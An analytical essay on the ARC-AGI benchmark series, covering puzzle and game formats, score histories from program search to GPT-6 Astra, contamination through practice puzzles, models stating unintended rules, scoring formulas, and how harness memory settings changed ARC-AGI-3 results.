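*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard format, in which a puzzle consists of grids of up to 30 by 30 cells, each in one of ten colours. The solver gets a few demonstrations, usually three, each showing a grid before and after some change. It must then produce the "after" version of a test grid, without instructions. It has two attempts, and every cell must be right. People see coloured squares, while language models usually get rows of digits from 0 to 9, each standing for a colour.

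Here is how a solver might approach an easy puzzle, invented for illustration:

1. In the first demonstration, a black grid contains a blue bar of three cells, a green bar of four and, at the bottom, a red bar of five. Afterwards the red bar is yellow and nothing else has changed. The solver guesses that red turns yellow.
2. In the second demonstration, a red bar stays red, and a green bar of six cells at the bottom turns yellow. The first guess was wrong. Both of the bars that changed were the lowest in their grid, but both were also the longest.
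3. In the third demonstration, the longest bar is at the top, and it turns yellow. Of the rules considered so far, only "the longest bar turns yellow" fits all three demonstrations.
4. The solver finds the longest bar in the test grid, colours it yellow and copies everything else exactly.

Most people can do this without having seen an ARC puzzle before, but average scores depend on who takes the test. Two people who tried the original private puzzles scored 97% and 98%. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, cite an average of 64% for a much larger group on the public evaluation puzzles, which are somewhat easier. (Vahdati and colleagues give 77% for what seems to be the same study.) A model that scores 80% could therefore be above or below "human level".

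### From program search to o3

The first public competition, in 2020, attracted 913 teams. The winner solved about 20% of the private puzzles by program search. Its developer had written a library of small operations, such as rotating a grid or cropping it to its largest object. For each puzzle, the software tried combinations of these operations until one reproduced all the demonstrations, then applied it to the test grid. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, most solvers over the next three years worked similarly. This method involves little understanding in the ordinary sense, but ARC-AGI-1 was vulnerable to it because most of its puzzles take only one or two steps of reasoning.

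During the same years, language models improved greatly on most other benchmarks but hardly at all on this one. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, 2023) found a large gap between GPT-4 and people even on ConceptARC, a set of simpler puzzles in the same format. The foundation's explanation is that a model that answers straight away can only retrieve and blend patterns from its training data. In 2026, it reported that the latest models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 if they couldn't reason before answering.

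The 2024 competition offered $600,000 for a score of 85%. Nobody won the prize, but one team reached 53.5% with test-time training, in which a model briefly trains on each puzzle's demonstrations before answering it. In December 2024, the foundation tested a preview of OpenAI's o3, a model that wrote out long chains of reasoning before answering. On 100 semi-private puzzles, it scored 76% at a low-effort setting and 88% at a high-effort one. Chollet called this "a genuine breakthrough".

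o3 was also very expensive to run on puzzles that take people about 30 seconds each. The foundation's leaderboard lists its low setting at about $200 a puzzle, and Vahdati and colleagues give about $4,500 a puzzle for its most expensive runs. A year later, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% for about $12 a puzzle, although Vahdati and colleagues attribute much of the saving to running fewer attempts in parallel.

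The o3 that OpenAI released to the public in April 2025 did much worse than the preview, which had scored 88%. The foundation measured 41% at low effort and 53% at medium effort. OpenAI had released a different version of the model, which used less computation. The 88% was genuine, but anyone who paid for o3 because of it got a different system from the one tested. This is a failure at step 1 of the inference from a score to AGI.

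CompressARC, a tiny program, shows how little a score reveals about efficiency. It took third place in the foundation's 2025 paper awards and has only 76,000 parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), while large language models have billions. It starts from random values for each puzzle, trains on that puzzle alone for about 20 minutes on an ordinary graphics card, and solves 20% of the public evaluation puzzles. Its designers built useful symmetries into the network, so it has some priors, but its only experience is the puzzle it is solving. o3 scored four times as high, but it had trained on an enormous amount of text. Nobody knows which of the two would have the higher value under Chollet's formula.

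### ARC-AGI-2

When ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025, ARC-AGI-1 was close to saturation. The new puzzles kept the format but required more steps, and each step often depended on the result of the one before. Some used symbols whose meaning the solver had to work out, or a rule that changed with the context. The foundation tested the puzzles on more than 400 members of the public and kept only those that at least two of them had solved. People needed about five minutes per puzzle, ten times as long as on ARC-AGI-1, and the average tester solved 60%.

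The new puzzles temporarily reopened the gap between people and machines. The average person scored 60% on them, close to the 64% on the old ones, though the two groups weren't strictly comparable. The released o3, which had scored 53% on the old puzzles, scored 3.0% on the new ones in May 2025. Its ability did not extend even to harder puzzles of a type it already knew, so step 3 failed.

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-2 score | Cost per puzzle |
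|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | OpenAI's o3, released version | 3.0% | – |
| November 2025 | NVARC, winner of the open competition | 24.0% | $0.20 |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 |
| Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with a harness by the company Poetiq | 54% | $31 |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% | $13.62 |
| July 2026 | Leading model | 92.5% | – |
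| September 2026 | OpenAI's own table for the GPT-6 Astra launch | 95.0% | – |

These results come from different conditions. NVARC ran on limited hardware against the fully private puzzles, while the commercial models ran on their providers' computers against the semi-private ones. The last figure is OpenAI's own, so it is weaker evidence than a score the foundation has verified. Poetiq's harness had the model repeatedly propose a solution, check it against the demonstrations and revise it. This added 23 percentage points without changing the model, at 38 times the cost.

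Vahdati and colleagues argue that scores fall by a factor of two to three from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2 for every kind of system, and that this points to a fundamental weakness at combining rules. This was a fair description of systems in 2025, but it doesn't fit the best models of early 2026 in their own survey, such as Gemini 3 Deep Think, which scored 96% on ARC-AGI-1 and 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2. They reply that such models do well on ARC-AGI-2 only by using a lot of computation, but at under $14 a puzzle, that objection is now more about efficiency than ability.

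### Preparing for a secret test

A developer can prepare a model for secret puzzles even if nobody has leaked them. A model that has only memorised the thousand or so public ARC puzzles can solve only those, while one that can reason a little can also solve similar puzzles. If the developer adds millions of practice puzzles, almost every hidden puzzle will resemble one the model has trained on, and the model will need only a little reasoning to solve it. Chollet and colleagues think ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 lost some of their value this way, because their private test puzzles were so similar in kind to the public ones.

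A model can produce its own practice material through the loop described earlier, in which it invents tasks and trains on its successful solutions. ARC is well suited to this because software can check a solution exactly, which it can't do for a history essay, for example. A proposed rule passes if it turns every demonstration's "before" grid into its "after" grid.

The puzzles are also not hard to make. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, built a program that produces thousands of them by combining a layout (a hollow rectangle surrounded by red dots, for example), a way of selecting objects (those inside the rectangle) and an action (colour them green). They checked 1,600 by hand and found problems in only 6.2%, which they corrected. They did this for research, but a company could generate puzzles the same way to train a system.

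One of their experiments shows how much more training data can improve skill. They trained a small neural network from scratch on three demonstrations of each puzzle, and it got 17.6% of new test grids right. The same kind of network trained on 24 demonstrations of each puzzle got 77.4%, more than any of the much larger language models they tested. In Chollet's terms, *θ* went up because *E* did, and the network was no better at learning than before. This preparation was easier than what ARC allows, because the extra demonstrations followed exactly the same rules as the test grids, whereas ARC's hidden puzzles have their own rules.

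NVARC's result suggests that training on practice puzzles has limits. The team openly used large numbers of synthetic puzzles (Vahdati and colleagues say the 2025 winners needed hundreds of thousands) and still reached only 24%. Its model was small and ran under tight restrictions, so a large company might score much higher with the same method. Still, practice puzzles alone seem unlikely to account for the gap between 24% and 95%.

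### The colour code

The foundation's most specific evidence of preparation came from its test of Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received grids of digits, with no mention of ARC or colours, but in its reasoning it wrote "Target is Green (3)" and "Pattern is Magenta (6)". ARC's own software displays 3 and 6 in those colours. Even if the model had been matching ARC's ten colours to the ten digits at random, it would have got both right only about once in 90 tries.

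This is strong evidence that Gemini 3's training data contained a good deal of ARC material and that the model recognised the format. It isn't evidence that the data included the hidden puzzles, because the colour code appears with the public ones. It also doesn't show that Google set out to train for the test, because researchers have discussed ARC online for years and any large collection of web text would include some of it. Chollet and colleagues say they can't tell whether the preparation was deliberate or quantify how much it helped.

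A better test of whether it helped would be to change the code and leave the puzzles alone, for example by swapping all the 3s and 7s. The logic of each puzzle would stay the same, so a model that relied only on the logic should do equally well. Preliminary experiments by Beger and colleagues on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 indicate that models do overfit to the standard digits. If larger experiments confirm this, it would be more serious than the colour names, because part of the score would depend on something unrelated to the puzzles.

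### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Even a model that has never practised can solve a puzzle without finding the rule its author intended. Beger, Melanie Mitchell and colleagues looked for such cases in ConceptARC, whose puzzles each focus on one simple idea, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". They gave 480 test items to o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and asked each model to state the rule as well as produce the grid. They then read each rule and classed it as intended, unintended but consistent with the demonstrations, or wrong.

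In one puzzle, the input is a row of colours, written as digits, and the answer is the middle one. Claude's rule was to find the least common digits, sort them, and return the second smallest, or the only one if there was just one. Suppose the demonstrations turn 3 5 8 into 5, and 2 2 7 2 2 into 7. Both rules fit these, and both give 4 for 1 4 9, so a test on that row could not distinguish them. But for 8 3 5 the intended answer is 3, and Claude's rule gives 5. Claude's rule also makes no sense for colours, because red isn't larger or smaller than green.

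With digits as input and access to programming tools, o3 got 75.6% of the grids right, slightly more than the 73% that people got in an earlier study. But about 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% for people. If only grids with the intended rule count, o3's score drops to about 55%. The researchers couldn't classify about 19% of the rules that people gave with correct grids, so people would score between 54% and 68%, depending on how many of those rules were the intended ones. People were probably ahead of o3 by this standard, but the lead could be small.

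The study has other weaknesses. A stated rule may not be the one that produced the grid, although the two matched in over 90% of the cases the researchers examined. Deciding whether a rule is the intended one takes judgement, and pairs of annotators agreed about 85% of the time. The models were also old by late 2026. The comparison with people isn't quite fair either, because people saw coloured pictures and the models were given digits. A person given only digits might well try sorting them. Beger and colleagues accept that nobody has tested this, but say they are challenging the assumption that a high score on these digits proves humanlike abstraction. That assumption looks wrong for about a quarter of o3's successes.

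When the models got pictures instead, accuracy understated how often they found the rule. With pictures and programming tools, o3 produced only 29.2% of the grids correctly but stated the intended rule 40.0% of the time. It often understood the puzzle but failed to draw the answer, sometimes because it misjudged the size of the grid, so a low score here partly reflects weak visual perception.

Mondorf and colleagues found a way to detect shortcuts without judging explanations. Each of their 1,600 puzzles has ten test grids instead of the usual one to three, so a rule that works by luck on one grid will probably fail on another. The best model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23%. Testing with only one grid per puzzle could easily overestimate how often the model had found the rule.

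The 23% is better than it first looks. If the model's successes had been scattered at random, it would have solved all ten grids in only about 1% of the puzzles, so it must have solved quite a few puzzles reliably. Some of its failures will also have been copying errors, and one wrong cell is enough to lose the point.

The same study tested eight openly available models on the original ConceptARC puzzles, public since 2023, and on the new ones. The average score fell from 54% on the originals to 31% on the new puzzles. Contamination may explain some of the drop, but the new puzzles may also be harder. For instance, the new counting puzzles require the solver to show the total as coloured stripes on top of the existing grid, while the originals usually required separate bars. The models ranked similarly on both sets, so the old scores were still useful for comparing them.

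### How much of the gain is reasoning

Chollet and colleagues still regard the gains since 2024 as genuine progress and say that reasoning models have shown "non-zero fluid intelligence". But they think a reasoning model can adapt to a new problem only if it already knows the surrounding area well, and that practice on ARC-like puzzles supplies this knowledge.

One argument for real reasoning is that models which answer immediately still do badly on ARC-AGI-1. They have read much the same web pages as the reasoning models, including pages about ARC, so having ARC in the training data can't by itself explain the reasoning models' higher scores. A critic could answer that reasoning models then go through extra training, which is when a developer would add practice puzzles. Settling this would require comparing two reasoning models that were identical except that only one had practised on ARC-like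 puzzles. Only the developers could easily run that comparison, and none appears to have published one.

Another argument is that reasoning models also improved outside puzzles. In 2025, they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad and solved every problem at a leading university programming contest. Practice on coloured grids can't explain those results, but the same kind of preparation could have raised performance in all three areas, because mathematics and programming, like ARC, have plentiful training data and answers that software can often check. Chollet and colleagues expect AI to make reliable progress wherever both conditions hold.

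Mondorf and colleagues add some evidence from the internal states of Qwen3.5-27B. As the model processes a puzzle, its state comes to resemble its state for other puzzles that need the same operation, such as moving or recolouring an object, even when the grids look quite different. Given two other puzzles chosen at random, only one of which needs the same operation, the model's state is closer to its state for that one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure hardly changes when the researchers compare only grids that look alike, which would not be expected of a system that merely matched surface patterns. However, the researchers haven't shown that the model uses this information to solve the puzzles.

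The foundation goes too far when it says that human reasoning isn't bound by knowledge. People who have never studied chemistry reason badly about chemical reactions, and chess masters see things in a position that beginners can't work out in an hour. It would be fairer to say that people need much less knowledge of an area than AI systems do before they can start to reason about it. Chollet's formula would measure this difference of degree if anybody could calculate it.

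A 95% score on ARC-AGI-2 therefore shows that a model can find and apply rules in puzzles of a familiar kind, including many rules that it has probably never met in exactly that form. It does not show how well the model would do on an unfamiliar kind of puzzle. The foundation concluded that hidden test material has to differ in kind from anything the public has seen, and it built ARC-AGI-3 out of games whose rules and goals the player has to discover.

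## ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, replaces the coloured puzzles with 135 short video games that come without instructions. The player has to work out what the controls do, how the objects on the screen behave and what counts as winning. A language model gets a prompt of a few sentences saying that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and that it will have its whole reply available on the next turn.

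The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. Depending on the game, a player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. The games assume the same core knowledge as the earlier puzzles, plus some intuitive physics and the idea that certain objects pursue goals. They contain no letters, numbers or pictures of real things.

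Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, recorded people thinking aloud as they played the public games, and listed the rules behind each one. The 25 public games have 320 rules that a player needs to finish them, or about 13 per game. In a game code-named BP35, for example, pressing left moves the player's piece one cell to the left unless a block is in the way. When gravity points upwards, the piece rises if the cell above it is free. Clicking on a green support removes it. A new player knows none of these rules and has to guess and try. One person thought an object in BP35 was a teleport pipe like those in Mario games, then dropped the idea after seeing what the object did.

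An ARC-AGI-2 puzzle comes with demonstrations, but in these games the player has to produce the evidence by choosing what to try. The foundation says the games test four abilities: exploring, building a model of how the game works, setting a goal, and making and carrying out a plan to reach it.

Each game has at least six levels. The first is a tutorial, and later levels add new rules or combine rules from earlier levels. To make sure that players need to understand a game to win, the foundation tested the games with software that pressed buttons at random. It wanted random play to win a level no more than once in 10,000 tries, but it allowed a higher rate for tutorials. Random play wins the first level of LS20 once in 355 tries.

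### Private games unlike the public ones

Only 25 of the games are public. Another 55 are semi-private, for testing commercial models, and the remaining 55 are fully private, for the foundation's annual competition. ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public puzzles for every private one. To make practice on the public games less useful, the foundation also made the private games harder and based them mostly on rules that don't appear in the public ones.

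The games also have to differ from one another. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation checked whether a single program could play two games and still be at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. If so, the games were probably too similar. Chollet's formula likewise uses the length of a program to measure how much there is to know.

This check is mainly a safeguard against near-duplicates. Two games can share most of their logic and still pass. Suppose the shortest program for each game has 100 lines, and a single program of 120 lines might play both. That is only 40% shorter than the 200 lines of the two separate programs, so the pair passes. A program that plays both games can't be shorter than the shortest program for either one, so with the shortest possible programs, the check rejects a pair only if one game's program already plays the other. The check may reject more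 pairs in practice, because the programs people write are longer than necessary.

The check also can't detect whether a game resembles an existing one. The foundation tried to avoid this, but players still found resemblances. Liu and colleagues found comparisons with something outside the game in 37 of the 144 completed human runs and in 26 of 119 completed runs by AI models with harnesses. One model compared the game LF52 to peg solitaire, and another used Lights Out, a puzzle in which pressing a lamp also switches its neighbours, to interpret FT09. The models recognised 7% to 11% of the rules before seeing them operate, compared with 4% for people. These results suggest that models use more than core knowledge in the public games, though the private games may be less familiar.

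### How the scoring works

The foundation's score, Relative Human Action Efficiency, measures how efficiently a player completes an unfamiliar level by comparing the number of moves it takes with the number people take. Only moves in the game count, so a model can reason at any length or run a program between moves without affecting its score.

The calculation, in the version the foundation adopted in April 2026, has four parts:

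1. For each completed level, divide the human baseline *h* by the number of moves the AI took, *a*, and square the result. An unfinished level scores zero.
2. Limit the level score to 1.15, so that an AI gets some credit for beating the baseline but can't make up for many failures with one lucky shortcut.
3. Average the level scores within each game, with level 1 counting once, level 2 twice, level 3 three times and so on. A game score can't exceed the share of this weight that belongs to completed levels, or 100% if the AI completes them all.
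4. Average the game scores.

Here is an example with five levels, each with a baseline of 10 moves:

| Level | Agent's moves | Level score | Weight × level score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | (10/10)² = 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | (10/10)² = 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 20 | (10/20)² = 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 40 | (10/40)² = 0.0625 | 0.25 |
| 5 | Not completed | 0 | 0 |

The weights add up to 15, so the agent's score is (1 + 2 + 0.75 + 0.25)/15, or 26.7%, although it completed 80% of the levels. Without the squaring it would have scored 36.7%. With perfect efficiency on the first four levels it would have scored 10/15, or 66.7%.

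In March, the baseline was the second-best human result on each level, and each level's score was capped at 1. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives two reasons for the change. On at least one level, players had to guess at an early choice, and a wrong guess ruled out the lowest number of moves, so the second-best result partly reflected luck. And a player who easily beat the baseline on every level but one still couldn't get 100%. If a player needs 9 moves on four of the five levels above and 13 on the third, the score is 91.8% under the March rules and 100% under the April rules.

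The foundation's documents give different values for the new limit. The formula printed in the April revision of the paper is min(1.15, *h*/*a*)², which limits the ratio before squaring it and so allows a level score of up to 1.3225. The paper's text puts the limit on the level score at 115%, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* also gives it as "at most 1.15". An agent that completes the first four levels in 8 moves each and the fifth in 20 scores 85% by the text and 96.5% by the formula. The foundation probably intended the limit in the text, since two of its other publications give the same limit. The discrepancy makes almost no difference for models that leave most levels unfinished.

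The squaring has attracted more criticism. *momom2's Shortform*, by a pseudonymous commenter, calls the headline comparison between humans and AI "basically p-hacking", which means adjusting an analysis until it gives the desired result. In momom2's view, the metric guarantees high human scores and marks down anything below them so heavily that it is close to a yes-or-no measure.

The foundation defends its scoring by arguing that a player who uses twice as many moves as a person should get less than half marks, because blind search would otherwise score too well. It had seen this approach win a preview competition in 2025. The winning entry was a small neural network that learned which moves would change the screen and tried those. It completed 18 levels and scored 12.58% on three hidden games, without anything most people would call understanding. A heavy penalty for wasted moves is reasonable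 in a test of learning efficiency.

But the penalty makes low scores hard to interpret. An agent that completes every level of a six-level game with five times the baseline number of moves scores 4%. An agent that matches people on the tutorial and then completes no further levels scores 1/21, or 4.8%. The second agent scores higher even though only the first has understood the game. Readers need the results for individual levels to tell these two kinds of failure apart.

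The foundation's later experience suggests that this problem is smaller for the best models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that once such a model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. If so, these models scored low mostly because they left levels unfinished, and squaring did not lower their scores much. The finding also contradicts the foundation's expectation before the launch that AI would solve games but waste many more moves than people do.

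The official tests also stop a model once it has used five times the human number of moves on a level, because a full run can cost tens of thousands of dollars. The cutoff makes little difference to the score, since a level completed that slowly would earn only 4%, but the results don't show whether the model would eventually have finished the level.

### What "humans solve 100%" means

At the launch, the foundation contrasted humans, who could solve 100% of the games, with AI models, which scored below 1%, but the two figures measure different things. The human figure means that for every game, at least two people completed all the levels. It does not mean that the average person would score 100%. The AI figure measures efficiency on every level, averaged over all games.

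To test the games, the foundation recruited members of the public in San Francisco and paid them $115–140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed. It did not select them for education or skill at puzzles. Each person saw a game only once, for at most 30 minutes. According to the paper, 486 participants made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. About ten people tried each game. If fewer than two completed it, the developers revised it or left it out.

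Two in ten is a low bar. If only one person in five can complete a game within the time limit, there is still about a 62% chance that at least two of ten testers will complete it and the game will enter the benchmark as one that "humans" can solve.

The foundation has published all 342 human attempts at the public games, which were the easier ones. Players completed the game in 145 of those attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried the game R11L completed it, but only 2 of 14 completed BP35.

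The same data give a rough idea of what an ordinary person would score. The foundation lists how many levels each player completed in the five public games that had exactly ten players. If every player had matched the baseline on each level they completed, their average score would have been 67% across the five games and 44% on the hardest. Their true average must have been lower, because about half of the people who complete a level need more moves than the median. A model that scores 30% is therefore closer to an ordinary person than its score suggests, and one that scores 100% is well above most people.

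On the other hand, the conditions may have made people do worse. They could earn another $5 by abandoning a hard game and starting an easier one, and some did. The foundation excluded the clearest cases of people rushing through many games with little effort. More people would probably have completed BP35 if they'd had an hour and no reason to move on.

The baseline has its own selection effect, because it leaves out people who got stuck. The foundation uses the upper median, which is the middle result, or the slower of the two middle results if the number of results is even. *VISTA* (2026) notes in its summary of the human testing that this median covers only people who completed the level. If three out of ten people complete a late level, the baseline is the second-fastest result of those three. Because the foundation sets a separate baseline for each level, a score of 100% means matching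 a composite player who never gets stuck in any game. No single person has done that, since participants tried only about nine games each.

The foundation replies that the baseline represents proficient human play, which ordinary people achieved on their first attempt, and that it became easier to match in April. The foundation could make a better reply from its definition of AGI. If AGI means being able to acquire any skill a human can, a game that two untrained people have completed is a fair test, even if the other eight failed. Someone who defines AGI as matching a typical adult should compare a model with the typical adult's score, which the foundation does not report.

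### Handmade harnesses

An official test gives every model the same short prompt and no tools, although a provider may run its own tools behind its interface, where outsiders can't see them. Critics call this rule arbitrary because a model may run Python if its developer has built it in, but not if a tester supplies it. Human players saw a coloured picture of the game, while models received the grid as text.

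The foundation's reasons come partly from an experiment. It hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tried the harnesses on the other public games, which the researchers hadn't seen. One harness, from a team at Duke University, let the model write Python code to search and analyse the record of its earlier moves. On a variant of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without this harness and 97.1% with it. On BP35, the model scored 0% either way.

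The foundation concludes that the text format can't be holding models back, since the model could master TR87 from text. Because the harness didn't help on BP35, the foundation also concludes that success with a handmade harness doesn't carry over to unseen games and is therefore a poor measure of progress towards AGI.

Both conclusions are too strong. TR87 wasn't one of the three games the harness was built around, so the 97.1% shows success carrying over to an unseen game. The harness helped with one new game, TR87, but not with another, BP35, which had the lowest human completion rate of any game. A harness that helps with moderately difficult games but not with the hardest would produce the same pattern.

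The result shows that the text format contained enough information to win. But code can pick out the objects in a grid of numbers, so the harness may have supplied something like eyesight, removing an obstacle that people never faced. It may also have done part of the reasoning by organising the model's memory in a way that suits these games. The experiment can't distinguish between these two explanations.

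Models do not always do better with images, as o3's results on ConceptARC showed. By autumn 2026, harnesses of very different designs were doing well on the public games. *VISTA* describes one that relies on images and stores what the model has seen, while another, called Schema, has the model write a program that simulates the game. Neither format seems to prevent models from doing well on these games.

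But the foundation's case for excluding handmade harnesses doesn't depend on the experiment, because a person can put any amount of knowledge about the games into a harness. To demonstrate this, the foundation published one that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying human players' moves. It keeps a separate leaderboard for harnesses, where developers report their own scores, and it doesn't accept results on the public games as evidence of progress towards AGI. It also expects the most general ideas from harnesses to become part of the models, as happened with writing out intermediate reasoning.

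This caution also applies to the comparison by Liu and colleagues, who found that models with good harnesses now get nearly perfect scores on the public games. After a rule first came into play, people took an average of 91 moves to recognise it, and models with harnesses took 24. These figures don't show that the models would also learn faster than people in private games, because the researchers had asked people to describe their thoughts in detail and not to worry about speed, and the harness developers could study the public games beforehand.

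### From 0.5% to 30% in four months

Claude Opus 4.6 had the best launch score under the April rules, 0.50%. Under the March rules, it had scored 0.25%, behind Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which led with 0.37%. The next models did no better, with GPT-5.5 scoring 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scoring 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* pointed out that ARC-AGI-3 scores can't be compared with those on the earlier benchmarks, which counted solved puzzles.

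On 1 June, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.5% in a test that cost about $10,000. According to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the model interpreted the screen as a system of objects, whereas its predecessor had treated it more like a picture. It completed some early levels but then pursued the wrong intermediate goal. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 7.8%. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, it was the first major commercial model to complete one of the games in an official test, and the full evaluation cost nearly $20,000.

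On 24 July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%, nearly four times the previous record. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model also completed five public games that no model had completed before. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, ARC Prize attributed the lead to stronger logical reasoning, which let the model explore and plan more independently. Opus 5 translated games into algebraic notation and worked out equations for reflections, which the foundation had not seen a model do before.

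The 30.16% score is better evidence than results on the five public games, which developers could have studied since March. It comes from private games that differ in kind from the public ones, and from a test without a handmade harness. Practice on invented games may still explain some of the gain, and the foundation acknowledges limits on how far it can discount such preparation. It can refuse a harness made for the benchmark, but it can't inspect the training data. Such practice should help less than it did with ARC-AGI-2, because the hidden games follow many rules that the public ones don't reveal, but outsiders can't tell how much less.

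In *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, OpenAI objected that the official harness discarded the oldest messages whenever the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. If each of a screen's 4,096 cells takes up two characters, the limit allowed only about 21 screens, while the completed human runs that Liu and colleagues recorded took 950 moves on average. A model could keep what it had learned by repeating it in its notes, but it lost its earlier observations. OpenAI changed two settings to let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its reasoning from one turn to the next and to condense older material instead of deleting it, a technique called compaction. The model's score tripled, and it wrote less text.

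Chollet largely accepted the objection. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he would exclude harnesses that are made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, and allow general settings available to all of a provider's customers. He conceded that comparisons may be less fair if providers use different settings, but found this acceptable as long as the settings and costs are clearly reported.

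His distinction is sensible, because a general memory feature contains no hints about the games and customers would use it in ordinary work too. It also affects how to read the July scores of 7.8% and 30.16%, which the two models got while managing their own notes. Their effort settings differed as well. GPT-5.6 Sol ran at its maximum, while the foundation had time to test Opus 5 only at "High". OpenAI's result suggests that a good part of GPT-5.6 Sol's low score came from forgetting what it had already worked out.

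## GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3: one model, two scores

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the 55 semi-private games in two harnesses, with and without the kind of memory that OpenAI had asked for. It published the results on launch day and reports best scores of 62.7% in its Standard harness and 99.9% in its Provider Adapter harness.

### What the model could remember

A turn in the Standard harness goes roughly like this:

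1. The harness sends the model the current screen as text, along with a record of earlier moves and the notes the model wrote with them.
2. The model reasons in private.
3. The model replies with a move and any notes it wants to keep.
4. The harness makes the move, stores the reply for the next turn and discards the private reasoning.

The harness prompts the model again if its structured reply has an invalid format, according to ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)*, so the error doesn't use up a move.

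In the Provider Adapter harness, the provider stores the private reasoning through step 4 and returns it to the model on the next turn. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the company's interface does this automatically if each request includes the identifier of the previous response. The foundation can't read the stored reasoning, so it calls this state "opaque". The adapter also condenses long conversations by compaction.

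Suppose that on move 30 the model pushes a blue block left towards a door to test whether the block is a key. If its reply contains only the word "left", then on move 31 in the Standard harness it has a record of the move but not of the reason for it. It has to rediscover the idea or try something else. A more careful player would have added a note such as "testing whether the blue block opens the door". With the adapter, the model keeps the idea whether or not it wrote it down.

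### Twelve runs

OpenAI lets customers choose how much effort Astra puts into reasoning before it answers. The foundation tried six settings in each harness:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
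| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

Memory affected Astra's score much more than reasoning effort did. With the adapter, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every effort setting. The Next Web pointed out that Astra with no reasoning effort in the adapter scored 34 points higher than Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness. Since the adapter contains no information about the games, Astra must have been able to work out the rules of most of the games it failed in the Standard harness. It seems to have failed them largely because it kept losing what it had worked out.

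It is less clear which kind of memory mattered. With effort set to none, the model should have little private reasoning to preserve, yet the adapter raised its score from 35.2% to 96.7%. Compaction or some other difference between the two interfaces probably caused most of the gain at this setting. The foundation doesn't appear to have published any runs with only one of the two features on.

The 17.5% at low effort is also odd, because it is half the 35.2% at no effort. ARC Prize runs each test only once, so some of the differences in the table will be luck. Each game is worth about 1.8 points, so the gap between 98.6% and 99.9% in the adapter is less than one game, while the drop at low effort is nearly ten. If Astra were equally good at both settings and luck alone decided every game, two runs would differ by this much only about once in thirty tries. Luck actually matters less than that,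 because some games are harder than others. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, though repeating the two runs would be a better check than this estimate.

The notes may explain the drop. With reasoning switched off, a model can work through a problem only in its visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps. At low effort, it can do some of that work in private reasoning, which the harness discards. Low effort might therefore let Astra reason slightly more but leave it with a much smaller record of its earlier thinking. This is speculation, but the foundation publishes replays of its runs, so anyone could begin to check it by comparing how much Astra wrote down at the two settings.

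In the adapter, every increase in effort made the test cheaper. This is probably because a model that thinks harder needs fewer turns, and every turn costs money. Across the 167 combinations of game and effort setting that Astra solved in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter. (Tokens are the fragments of words in which a language model reads and writes.)

Even so, Astra was expensive compared with people. The 99.9% run cost about $342 per game, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. All twelve runs also exceeded the $10,000-per-run limit in the foundation's testing policy, so it evidently makes exceptions. Anyone who defines AGI as learning "as efficiently as a human" has to say whether efficiency means moves or money, because Astra does well on moves but badly on cost.

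### The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI's launch announcement put Astra's 99.9% next to a score of 7.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A footnote explained that Astra had run with two changed settings, but it didn't say that Sol had been tested without them. The Next Web repeated the comparison in its launch coverage and later corrected it.

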